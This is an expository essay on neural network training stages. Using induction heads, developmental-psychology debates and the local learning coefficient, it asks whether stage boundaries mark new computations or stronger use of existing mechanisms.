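# Whether Stage Boundaries in Neural Network Training Mark New Computations or Stronger Use of Existing Ones

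## Training stages, transformers and induction heads

A training stage is a period of training in which a neural network changes in one characteristic way, by some chosen measure. A stage boundary is the training step that separates one stage from the next. A boundary is evidence that something about the network changed, but it doesn't show whether the network now performs a new computation or relies more strongly on a mechanism it already had. Much of the work on this question concerns small language models. Early in training, these models predict each piece of text from the piece just before it. Later, they also copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same piece.

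### Loss, checkpoints and stages

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameter values and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. At each step, a procedure called the optimiser measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce that error, and moves it slightly in that direction.

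The measure of error is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Its loss at a given position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the loss of the whole network is the average over positions and texts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } -\log p(t_{k+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_k)$$

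With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the network gives the right token a probability of one half. A network that spread its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens would have a loss of about 8.5 at every position.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with 3,355,016 parameters for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens of mixed text. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters, every ten steps. A researcher can run any of the 5,000 checkpoints on any text and examine its internal workings.

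The update rule and the learning rate, which scales each update, stayed the same throughout this run, so the training procedure itself doesn't define any stages. The network's behavior still changes unevenly, but the loss curve shows little of this because it averages over many different predictions. Dividing the run into stages gives researchers a handful of intervals to explain instead of thousands of checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues placed their boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient, a geometric measure of how simple the network's current solution is. Other researchers place them at bends in the loss curve.

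After dividing training into five intervals, the researchers used separate measurements to find out what had changed in each. They matched the first four to the learning of token pairs, the learning of common longer sequences, the formation of previous-token heads and the formation of induction heads. They found no significant change in the fifth. Later papers have adopted these labels but differ on the fifth stage. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes it as convergence, while *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists its main changes as undetermined. These labels record what researchers could measure during each stage. Knowing that induction heads formed in the fourth stage is not enough to tell whether they were a new computation or a stronger use of existing ones. That also requires knowing how the network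 works.

### The two-layer attention-only transformer

The network is a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. The simplified version has two attention layers and no MLPs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, chose it because its workings can be written out almost completely. They also called the lack of MLPs a major weakness of their work, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Conclusions about stages in these small networks have the same limitation.

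A transformer receives text as tokens. In the 5,000-token vocabulary of Hoogland and colleagues, the name "Dursley" is three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 256 numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

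The parts that do the reading and adding are attention heads, eight in each layer, working in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head first computes three shorter vectors at every position by multiplying $x_i$ with three learned matrices:

- a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$
- a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$
- a value, $v_i = W_V x_i$

The head then takes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ of the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax converts the dot products into attention weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

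Elhage and colleagues stress that these calculations fall into two separable halves. Queries and keys determine which position a head takes information from, while values and outputs determine what it takes and how that affects the prediction. In principle, one half could stay unchanged during training while the other changes completely.

### Bigram and n-gram prediction

The simplest thing a language model can do well is predict the next token from the current one alone. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and bigram statistics record how often each token follows another in the training data. After "Barack", "Obama" is likely, whatever the rest of the text is about. Predicting from these statistics requires no attention. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with zero layers, which embeds a token and unembeds it again, so its logits come from $W_U W_E$, the product of the unembedding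 and embedding matrices. No information moves between positions, so the network can at best approximate the bigram statistics. Every deeper transformer also contains this product as a direct path from input to output, alongside whatever the attention heads contribute.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The small vocabulary splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux". A network that predicts "ux" after "L" and "in" does better than bigram statistics allow, because many tokens can follow "in". The network needs attention and some information about position to use the token before last.

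Elhage and colleagues found that networks with a single attention layer mostly combine bigram prediction with skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current one together make a third more likely, as "keep" and "in" do for "mind". Each head stores these patterns in factored form, which causes characteristic errors. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

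Single-layer networks copy from the context to some extent. Elhage and colleagues examined one in which 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, meaning they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. But such a head attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next according to statistics learned in training. If "D" and "urs" never occurred together in the training data, one earlier appearance of "Dursley" would do little to help the network predict "urs" after a later "D".

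### The induction circuit on one sequence

An induction circuit removes that dependence. It consists of a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mr Dursley was proud. Mr D", and the next token should be "urs". The circuit uses the following positions. The phrases in the right-hand column stand for directions in the residual stream.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
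|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | (no earlier token) |
| 2 | D | "preceded by Mr" |
| 3 | urs | "preceded by D" |
| 4 | ley | "preceded by urs" |
| 5–7 | was, proud, . | likewise |
| 8 | Mr | "preceded by ." |
| 9 | D | "preceded by Mr" |

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies over the identity of the token there. Position 3 now holds both its own token, "urs", and the information that "D" came before it.

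In the second layer, the induction head at position 9 forms a query from the current token, "D". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote to the residual stream, so the key at position 3 encodes "preceded by D". This key matches the query, so nearly all the attention weight goes to position 3. The value there comes from that position's own token, "urs", and the output raises the logit of "urs". At position 8, the head matched the query "Mr" with position 2 in the same way and raised the logit of "D". When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

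The match can be written down. Leaving aside position information, layer normalisation and all other heads, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is $x_j = e(t_j) + M e(t_{j-1})$, where $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $M$ is the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. The induction head's score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ then contains the term

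$$e(t_i)^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K M \, e(t_{j-1})$$

with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belonging to the induction head. If the matrices in the middle are such that this term is large whenever $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token, the head finds repetitions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys. They mention a second possible algorithm for networks that keep position information in the residual stream. The model of Hoogland and colleagues feeds position directly into the attention calculation instead, so the route through shifted keys is the one that matters here.

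The formula also shows why one ordinary attention layer is not enough. The score has to depend on the token before the one attended to, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a head without information from an earlier layer has access only to the two tokens it is comparing.

The rule is the same for any pair of tokens, so it can be tested on random ones. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer network on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where bigram statistics from real text are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the token that would come next. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by this behaviour. In ordinary prose, a network's mistakes can also be evidence of the rule. Olsson and colleagues compared a network before and after its induction heads formed, using the opening paragraph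 of a Harry Potter novel. The later version was much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Circuits in trained networks are more complicated than the example. Hoogland and colleagues identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads in their model. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software error in their analysis and found that two of their induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

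Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found the same mechanism in Claude Haiku 3.5, a full-scale language model from Anthropic. For ordinary copying, they describe attention heads that pair a query for "current token is X" with a key for "token after X". They also found heads that match more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", matching on the vowel sound and then copying the line break as a literal induction head would. Another head, which earlier work had linked to measuring line width, turned out to do three unrelated jobs. A single head can therefore carry out more than one mechanism, and it can take on a new role without giving up an old one.

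### An operation added or an operation turned up

A bigram predictor always makes the same prediction after "D", while an induction head's prediction depends on what followed "D" earlier in the same text. Described this way, a network that goes from the first to the second clearly seems to have gained an operation.

The network's architecture makes this less obvious. Its logits are a sum to which the direct path and every head contribute throughout training. Heads that copy are common even in single-layer networks. Some weak form of matching and copying may therefore have been present well before any boundary, and training may only have strengthened it. Alternatively, the ingredients may have been present but unconnected, with a previous-token head whose output no later head used. These possibilities differ in what the earlier network could have done if its parts had only been amplified.

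Suppose an attention head compares 100 positions, and the correct match has a score of $s$ while the other 99 positions have a score of zero. The correct position then receives a share $e^s/(e^s+99)$ of the attention. At $s = 1.5$ that is about 4 percent, too little to affect many predictions. Doubling both the query and the key matrix multiplies the score by four, to 6, and raises the share to 80 percent. The model's behaviour would look as if it had gained a new ability, although training had only scaled up an existing match. If the matrices did not already favour identical tokens, scaling them up would only amplify an arbitrary pattern and would not produce induction, however large the increase.

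How far the parameters move does not show whether a network has developed a new computation or is making stronger use of an existing one. Every change in a network happens through small updates, and Hoogland and colleagues' checkpoints are only ten updates apart. Even a computation with no precedent in the earlier network would therefore develop gradually, with each checkpoint closely resembling the one before. A large movement does not prove that anything new has appeared, either. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating all the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream can change practically every parameter without changing the network's behavior.

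## What would count as a new computation

### Qualitative change in developmental psychology

Researchers can't tell whether a computation is new from the size of a parameter change alone, so they need a testable definition of "new". Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem, because they too divide a continuous process into stages. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking passes through four stages. An article from the AFT, an American teachers' union, describes each stage as a long period of little change followed by a large, rapid shift.

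Much of the debate has been about the shift Piaget placed at the start of the school years, when children come to understand conservation. An experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage and asks whether the two still weigh the same. Younger children say one is now heavier, while older children say they still weigh the same.

John Flavell argued in 1971 that moving from one stage to the next involves a major qualitative reorganisation of thought. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, start from this claim in their tests of stage transitions. Flavell did not require all of a stage's abilities to appear at the same time. Psychologists disagreed about what evidence could show that a reorganisation had happened.

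In *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, Brainerd (1978) accepted Piaget's stages as descriptions but denied that they explained anything. A description divides continuous change into ordered segments, and other divisions might work equally well. He argued that a stage can explain behaviour only if researchers can measure the stage's causes separately from the behaviour. Without such a measure, saying that a boy sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage only restates that he sucks his thumb. Brainerd's example of a better theory was a five-stage account of how salamander embryos learn to swim, which ties each movement to observable events in the nervous system.

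Stage labels for neural networks can be circular. Saying that a network completes repeated names because it has entered the induction-head stage explains nothing if those completions are the only evidence for the stage. The explanation becomes informative once a researcher has found the heads separately, for example by examining where they attend.

Brainerd also objected to using order as evidence. Piaget had argued that stages are real partly because children everywhere acquire certain abilities in the same sequence. But multiplication is repeated addition, so no valid test could find a child who can multiply but not add. Brainerd called sequences like this, where the later ability includes the earlier one, measurement sequences. The appearance of previous-token heads before induction circuits is partly a measurement sequence. An induction circuit contains a previous-token head and can't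 work before that head exists, so the order is weak evidence about whether the circuit was new.

Several scholars replied in the same issue. Robert Ennis thought the demand for separate measurement was too strict, since atoms and genes explained a great deal before anyone could measure them independently. Flavell distinguished what causes a stage from what it explains. A child's way of reasoning can explain her answer even if nobody knows how she came to reason that way. Likewise, a researcher can know exactly how an induction head produces a prediction without knowing whether a weaker version of it existed a thousand training steps earlier.

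In two other replies, Kurt Fischer and the anatomist Kathleen Gibson agreed that development is mostly gradual but disagreed about whether it produces anything new. Fischer granted that the evidence did not support abrupt change at fixed ages, but he held that new kinds of skill emerge, for instance when infants who could only act on things begin to represent them. Gibson argued from the growth of the brain that children's abilities should develop from rudimentary forms already present in infancy. Nearly all areas of a human infant's cortex contain some myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, by six months, and the cortex then matures gradually until puberty or later. Her data show that the tissue was in place early, but they don't show that infants already had any particular ability.

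Robert Siegler's overlapping-waves theory allows for both kinds of change. According to a textbook caption in Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model*, children of any one age use several strategies, rely increasingly on the more advanced ones, and also discover new ones. Suppose a girl usually adds 2 and 9 by counting from one, but occasionally counts on from nine. If she goes from using the second strategy 10 percent of the time to 80 percent, she becomes much faster without having learned a new way to add. Her average speed alone would not reveal this. To address the problem, a grant summary on Grantome describes recording children's behaviour trial by trial while it is changing. Researchers have since modelled the waves statistically, as in *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012), and a similar method fits a network's outputs as a mix of strategies.

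A child usually picks one strategy per problem, so a researcher can count how often the child uses each. In a transformer, however, every mechanism contributes to every prediction, and training changes how strongly each one contributes.

### Speed of change and kind of change

Suddenness is easier to observe than newness, and researchers have often treated one as a sign of the other. Van der Maas and Molenaar gave suddenness a precise meaning by using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump while the conditions controlling them change smoothly. In the model they use most, the cusp, the behaviour $Z$ settles at a value that satisfies

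$$Z^3 - YZ - X = 0$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the controlling conditions. Suppose $Y$ stays at 3 while $X$ slowly rises from −3. $Z$ creeps upward and reaches −1 when $X$ reaches 2. At that point the solution it was following disappears, and $Z$ jumps to 2. If $X$ then falls again, $Z$ doesn't drop back until $X$ reaches −2, provided the system stays in its current state as long as it can. This dependence on the direction of change is known as hysteresis.

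Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight signs of such a transition, including hysteresis, scores that form two clusters with few in between, and strong reactions to small disturbances. They don't accept two clusters alone as sufficient evidence. In one study of 560 children aged four to eight, conservation scores formed two clear clusters, as expected from a jump. Fast but continuous growth could produce the same pattern, because few children would be tested while they were partway through it. Van der Maas and Molenaar also exclude jumps that result from an abrupt change in the cause, such as starting at a new school. The equivalent for a network would be a sudden change of learning rate or training data.

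A transition could show all eight signs without involving anything new. To illustrate the cusp, van der Maas and Molenaar borrow the example of a frightened dog that grows steadily angrier and suddenly switches from fleeing to attacking. The dog was able to attack all along. Either a sudden or a gradual change can therefore involve a new computation or stronger use of an existing one.

| | Gradual change | Abrupt change |
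|---|---|---|
| **Existing mechanisms, new strengths** | Over several months, a child relies more and more on a way of adding that she already knew | A frightened dog that could always attack switches from flight to attack |
| **New mechanism** | Infants slowly develop the ability to represent objects they could previously only handle | A child counts on from the larger number for the first time and uses the method from then on |

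### Mechanisms and their strengths

The rows of the table can be written as an equation. At training step $t$, let the network's logits for an input $x$ be

$$f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(t)\, g_i(x)$$

Each $g_i$ is one mechanism, such as a bigram table or a copying head, and $a_i(t)$ is its strength at training step $t$. Reweighting changes only the strengths $a_i$. A new computation adds a term $g_{n+1}$ that no choice of strengths for the earlier mechanisms could reproduce.

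An attention head's strength has two components: how much its output counts and how sharply it attends. Doubling the head's query and key matrices sharpens its attention, which is different from multiplying its output by a constant. We therefore write the mechanism as $g_i(x; b_i)$, where $b_i$ multiplies the attention scores, and keep $a_i$ as the weight on the output. A change in $a_i$ or $b_i$ alone is still reweighting.

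The equation leaves open how specifically to describe each mechanism, and whether a computation counts as new can depend on that choice. If "attend to an earlier token and copy something" counts as a mechanism, many one-layer networks already have it, so the arrival of induction is a reweighting of existing mechanisms.

Brainerd found the same weakness in Piaget's account of a problem about a snail on a board. The snail can crawl forwards or backwards while the board moves either way, and the child has to work out where the snail ends up. Piaget reported that children don't solve this until adolescence, and he credited adolescents with a new mental structure of four operations: leaving everything as it is, reversing the snail, reversing the board and reversing both. Brainerd pointed out that a much easier task, number conservation, has the same structure. In that task, the experimenter can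 lengthen or shorten either of two rows of objects. Primary-school children solve it, so at that level of abstraction they have the supposedly new structure years before adolescence.

A useful description of a computation must be specific enough to predict the network's output on new inputs. The induction rule meets this standard because it applies to any pair of tokens.

### The redescription objection

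A sceptic can accept that description and still deny that anything new ever appears. Any mechanism found late in training can go on the list from the beginning with a strength of zero:

$$f_0(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(0)\, g_i(x) + 0 \cdot g_{n+1}(x)$$

Training then only raises $a_{n+1}$, and every new computation becomes a reweighting. The algebra is correct, so the distinction between new computations and reweightings has no content if we can write the list of computations after inspecting the finished network.

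A mechanism counts as present in the earlier checkpoint only if a researcher can isolate it in that checkpoint's parameters and produce the behaviour in question by amplifying it. A mechanism that a sceptic describes as present with a strength of zero fails this test, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

This condition is too easy to meet on its own. A network with millions of random parameters contains faint traces of many patterns, and a determined search will find some that look useful. The biologist Herman Epstein made a similar point in his reply to Brainerd, remarking that a clever experimenter can elicit a behaviour in children before its normal age. So amplification must work better at the earlier checkpoint than at random initialisation, with the same search method and limits on the scaling factors.

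A head with random weights should pick the correct position out of 100 only about 1% of the time, no matter how much a researcher sharpens its attention. A head that already gives matching tokens a slightly higher score should do far better when sharpened. The researcher has to check this on tokens not used in the search, because otherwise the search itself could have produced the success.

Defined this way, presence is a matter of degree and depends partly on the method. A better search may isolate a mechanism that a cruder one missed, so failed amplification is weaker evidence than successful amplification. The test also has to cover several checkpoints. If amplification starts to outperform random initialisation 2,000 steps before a boundary, the mechanism arose before the boundary, and the boundary marks its growth. Checkpoints in the middle of a change may give mixed results. Flavell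 similarly suggested that children's thinking may be more uniform at the beginning and end of acquiring an ability than in the middle.

### An example with random tokens

Researchers can use random text to measure the difference between a rescaled mechanism and a new one. They can choose two tokens, A and B, at random from a vocabulary of 5,000 and place the pair somewhere in a sequence of other random tokens. They can then show the network A again and test whether it predicts B.

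A bigram table gives each possible next token $b$ a fixed probability $q(b \mid A)$ that doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence. Since B is equally likely to be any of the 5,000 tokens, the table's average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{b} \ln q(b \mid A) \;\ge\; \ln 5000 = 8.52$$

The table's average loss is lowest when all its probabilities are equal. Setting all its logits to zero achieves this, with a loss of 8.52 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Rescaling the logits can't lower the loss any further, and making the table's preferences stronger raises it. An induction head that gives B a probability of 0.9 has a loss of $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ nats.

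A network with a weak induction head has a loss between these values. In the earlier example, the head compares 100 positions with a match score of 1.5. Suppose that each position holds a different token, that the head would give B a probability of 0.9 if all its attention went to the right position, and that the rest of the network gives every token the same logit. The network's loss is then 8.06. Raising the match score to 6 lowers the loss to 0.65.

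| Predictor | Average loss on B, in nats |
|---|---|
| Bigram table with 90 percent on one favourite token | 10.82 |
| Bigram table with no preferences | 8.52 |
| Induction head with a match score of 1.5 | 8.06 |
| The same head with a match score of 6 | 0.65 |
| Induction head that gives B a probability of 0.9 | 0.11 |

A network that goes from 8.06 to 0.65 has reweighted a computation it already had. No bigram table can reach a value as low as 8.06, so the network was already doing some form of matching.

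An earlier value of 8.52 is harder to interpret. The network may have had no matching mechanism, a mechanism whose effect another head cancelled, or all the necessary parts without a connection between them. Telling these cases apart requires examining the network's internals.

### Recombination and simplification

In recombination, the parts already exist and training connects them. The snail problem is a human example because, according to Piaget, younger children understand the snail's movement and the board's movement separately but cannot combine them. Gibson used the same problem in her reply to argue that understanding each part doesn't guarantee the ability to combine them.

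Early in training, a transformer might contain a previous-token head and, in the next layer, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. At the second "D" in "Mr Dursley was proud. Mr D", the later head attends to the first "D", one position too early to copy "urs". If its keys came from the previous-token head's output, it would attend to "urs" instead. A researcher can test this at the earlier checkpoint by replacing each position's key with the key of the position before it. If the head then performs induction, it could already match and copy tokens, and only its connection to the previous-token head was missing.

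No rescaling of the separate heads would have produced this result, so recombination also gives the network an operation it could not perform before. It differs from other new computations in that training has to do much less to produce it, so the table of predictions below uses "new computation" only for cases in which at least one necessary part was also missing.

In simplification, the network instead loses structure while keeping its main behaviour. For example, two previous-token heads might do the same job until one fades and the other takes over completely. In the equation, this looks like a reweighting in which one strength falls to zero. Amplification can again distinguish reweighting from lost structure. The head was only weakened if amplifying what remains of it restores its old function, and its structure is gone if nothing recognisable comes back.

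Several of these outcomes can occur at a single boundary, since different behaviours may change for different reasons, so each test should be about one specific behaviour. The predictions below use induction on repeated random pairs and compare a checkpoint before the boundary with one after it.

| Test | Reweighting | New computation | Recombination | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss on B before the boundary | Usually somewhat below 8.52 | 8.52 or higher | 8.52 or higher | Already low, and it stays low |
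| Fit the later outputs as a mix of the earlier strategies | Good fit with changed proportions | Poor fit on repeated pairs | Poor fit on repeated pairs | Good fit, possibly with fewer strategies |
| Amplify mechanisms at the earlier checkpoint | Induction appears, more strongly than at random initialisation | No better than at random initialisation | Each part does its own job better, but induction doesn't appear | Little gain, because induction already works |
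| Connect the parts by hand at the earlier checkpoint | Little gain beyond amplification | Fails, because a part is missing | Induction appears | Little gain |
| Remove the later circuit's components from both checkpoints | Harms induction at both, usually more at the later one | Harms induction only at the later one | Harms the parts' separate jobs at the earlier one and induction at the later one | Less harm at the earlier one if duplicate parts can take over |
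| Resume training from the earlier checkpoint with only the strengths free to change | Induction improves as before | Induction doesn't appear | Induction doesn't appear until the connecting weights can change too | Surplus parts can switch off but cannot merge |

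## What a plateau in the local learning coefficient shows

Every test of a stage boundary compares two checkpoints, and researchers need to know what the boundary marks before choosing them. Hoogland and colleagues define their boundaries using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which roughly measures how precisely training has to set the parameters to keep the loss low. A new computation may require more precision, but so may other changes, and in some stages the LLC falls.

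### Volume near a solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC at a local minimum $w^*$, a setting of the parameters with no lower loss nearby. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and collect all nearby settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. Their volume $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and for small $\epsilon$ it follows the law

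$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, matter less. When $m$ is 1, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$.

Suppose a network has one parameter $w$ and the loss is $w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC. When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions add, so a network with $d$ parameters has an LLC of $d/2$ if the loss is quadratic in every direction. Degenerate solutions, where the parameters can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss,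 have an LLC below $d/2$.

The LLC doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. With a loss of $100w^2$, the interval is a tenth as long as with $w^2$ at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2.

Lau and colleagues interpret the LLC as a measure of complexity, because halving an already small error takes about $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the parameters. They stress that this is complexity for one particular architecture. In an artificial example, a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 blends two functions:

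$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

Here $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At $w = 1$ the network computes $f_1$ and the LLC is 1/2. At $w = 0$ it computes $f_2$, which is far more complicated, but the LLC is only 1/16 because small movements of $w$ away from zero hardly change $w^8$. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived and think the LLC of real neural networks may depend less on the architecture, but they leave that open. Until someone settles it, a higher LLC doesn't by itself mean that a network computes something more complicated.

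### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the parameters around $w^*$ and measure how much the loss rises on average. They draw the perturbed parameters from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$. The estimate is

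$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

A model with one parameter $w$ and loss $w^2$ shows why this works. If localisation is weak enough to ignore, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. Their average loss is also $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, which is the exact LLC. The same calculation for $w^4$ gives 1/4.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step resembles an ordinary training step and takes about as much compute, but it also pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.

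A larger product $n\beta$ makes the estimate sensitive to smaller differences in loss. Lau and colleagues recommend $\beta = 1/\ln n$. Hoogland and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, setting $n\beta$ to $m/\ln m$, where $m$ is now the batch size. For their language model $m$ was 100, so $n\beta$ was about 21.7. An estimated LLC of 10 then means that the perturbed networks' loss was on average 0.46 nats higher than the checkpoint's. Structure that affects the loss much less than this has little influence on the estimate.

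Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Theory gives exact LLCs for these networks, and the estimates matched them in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when training had found the minimum only approximately. Other architectures usually have no known exact value, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between networks that share the same settings. In one such comparison, they varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum used to train an image classifier. Most runs reached a training loss of zero, but their LLCs differed.

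*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) is more cautious about absolute values. In principle the choice of $\beta$ should cancel out of the estimate, but in practice it changes the result, and the theoretically justified value was too small to give stable estimates in the models studied. The theory of SGLD also has gaps. Estimates for the Pythia language models were only in the hundreds, though the models have millions to billions of parameters. Comparing successive checkpoints under fixed settings is safer than relying on any single estimate.

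### From the LLC curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, resetting the random seed each time so that every estimate used the same sequence of noise. They used a Gaussian process to fit a smooth curve to the noisy estimates, then marked the training steps where the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the step was zero or nearly zero.

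A boundary is easy to place at a peak or trough of the curve, where the slope passes through zero. The curve can also rise, level off and rise again without becoming completely flat. Hoogland and colleagues count this as a plateau if the slope is closer to zero there than on either side and falls below a chosen tolerance. The result therefore depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of logarithmic time. Once a researcher has fixed these, a program can place the boundaries without further judgment.

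On a logarithmic time scale, a late shoulder must be much flatter per step than an early one to count as a plateau. If the LLC rises by 0.0001 per step, its slope in logarithmic time is 0.1 at step 1,000 but 10 at step 100,000. Peaks and troughs occur at the same steps on either scale, because a slope of zero is zero on both.

The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) barely changes during a plateau and changes mostly between plateaus. Suppose a researcher finds a stage boundary at a plateau at step 40,000 and compares the checkpoints at steps 39,000 and 41,000. The estimated LLC is nearly the same at both, and the networks may be too. To learn what the preceding stage contributed, the researcher should compare step 40,000 with the previous plateau. Those checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, and a mechanism could have appeared anywhere between them.

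Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages. A small new mechanism may leave no plateau, and a single stage may contain several developments.

### The free energy argument

Hoogland and colleagues chose plateaus because of a result about Bayesian inference. Gradient training produces one setting of the parameters, whereas Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting, given $n$ examples. The probability of a region $W$ depends on its local free energy,

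$$F_n(W) = -\ln \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior, the distribution before any data. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that, for large $n$ and under certain technical conditions,

$$F_n(W) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*) \ln n$$

where $w^*$ is the best solution in the region. A region can thus win by having a lower loss or a lower LLC. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the LLC term only with its logarithm, so accuracy counts for more as the data accumulate.

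If one region has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 3 higher than another, which region is more probable depends on the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces the first region's free energy by 10 and the higher LLC raises it by 20.7, so the simpler region is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the increase is 27.6, so the more complex region is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 2,300 examples. Near that point, every 260 or so additional examples shift the odds toward the more complex region by a factor of ten, so most of the probability moves there quite quickly.

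The two regions contain different solutions, and the probability doesn't have to pass through the solutions between them. This is why Hoogland and colleagues expect a change in the LLC to reflect a qualitative change in the network. They expect the change to be more gradual in larger networks, with pauses while training stays near one solution. They also acknowledge that the general connection between Bayesian inference and gradient training is not yet understood. In the formula, $n$ is the number of examples, which doesn't correspond directly to the number of training steps.

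Even if the analogy holds, the formula contains only the loss and the LLC of each solution. Two solutions can lie in different regions while one uses stronger versions of the other's mechanisms.

### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

The best evidence that both kinds of learning move between the same solutions comes from a very small network. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. It has six inputs, of which only one is active at a time, and two hidden dimensions. Its output is

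$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ belongs to one input and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that several arrangements in which the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction.

| Arrangement | Output for the sixth input | Loss | Exact LLC |
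|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always zero | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | Always 1/12 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | Responds to the input | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

In the pentagon, the network reproduces five of the inputs, and the sixth arrow and its bias are free to vary. The hexagon fixes that arrow's two coordinates and its bias, which adds 3/2 to the LLC.

Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian distribution at different sample sizes. The free energy formula, with its constant terms included, predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and in the samples this happened between 600 and 700. They then trained the network in the usual way on 1,000 examples, starting close to an arrangement of four arrows. The loss repeatedly plateaued at levels matching the known critical points before dropping, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop.

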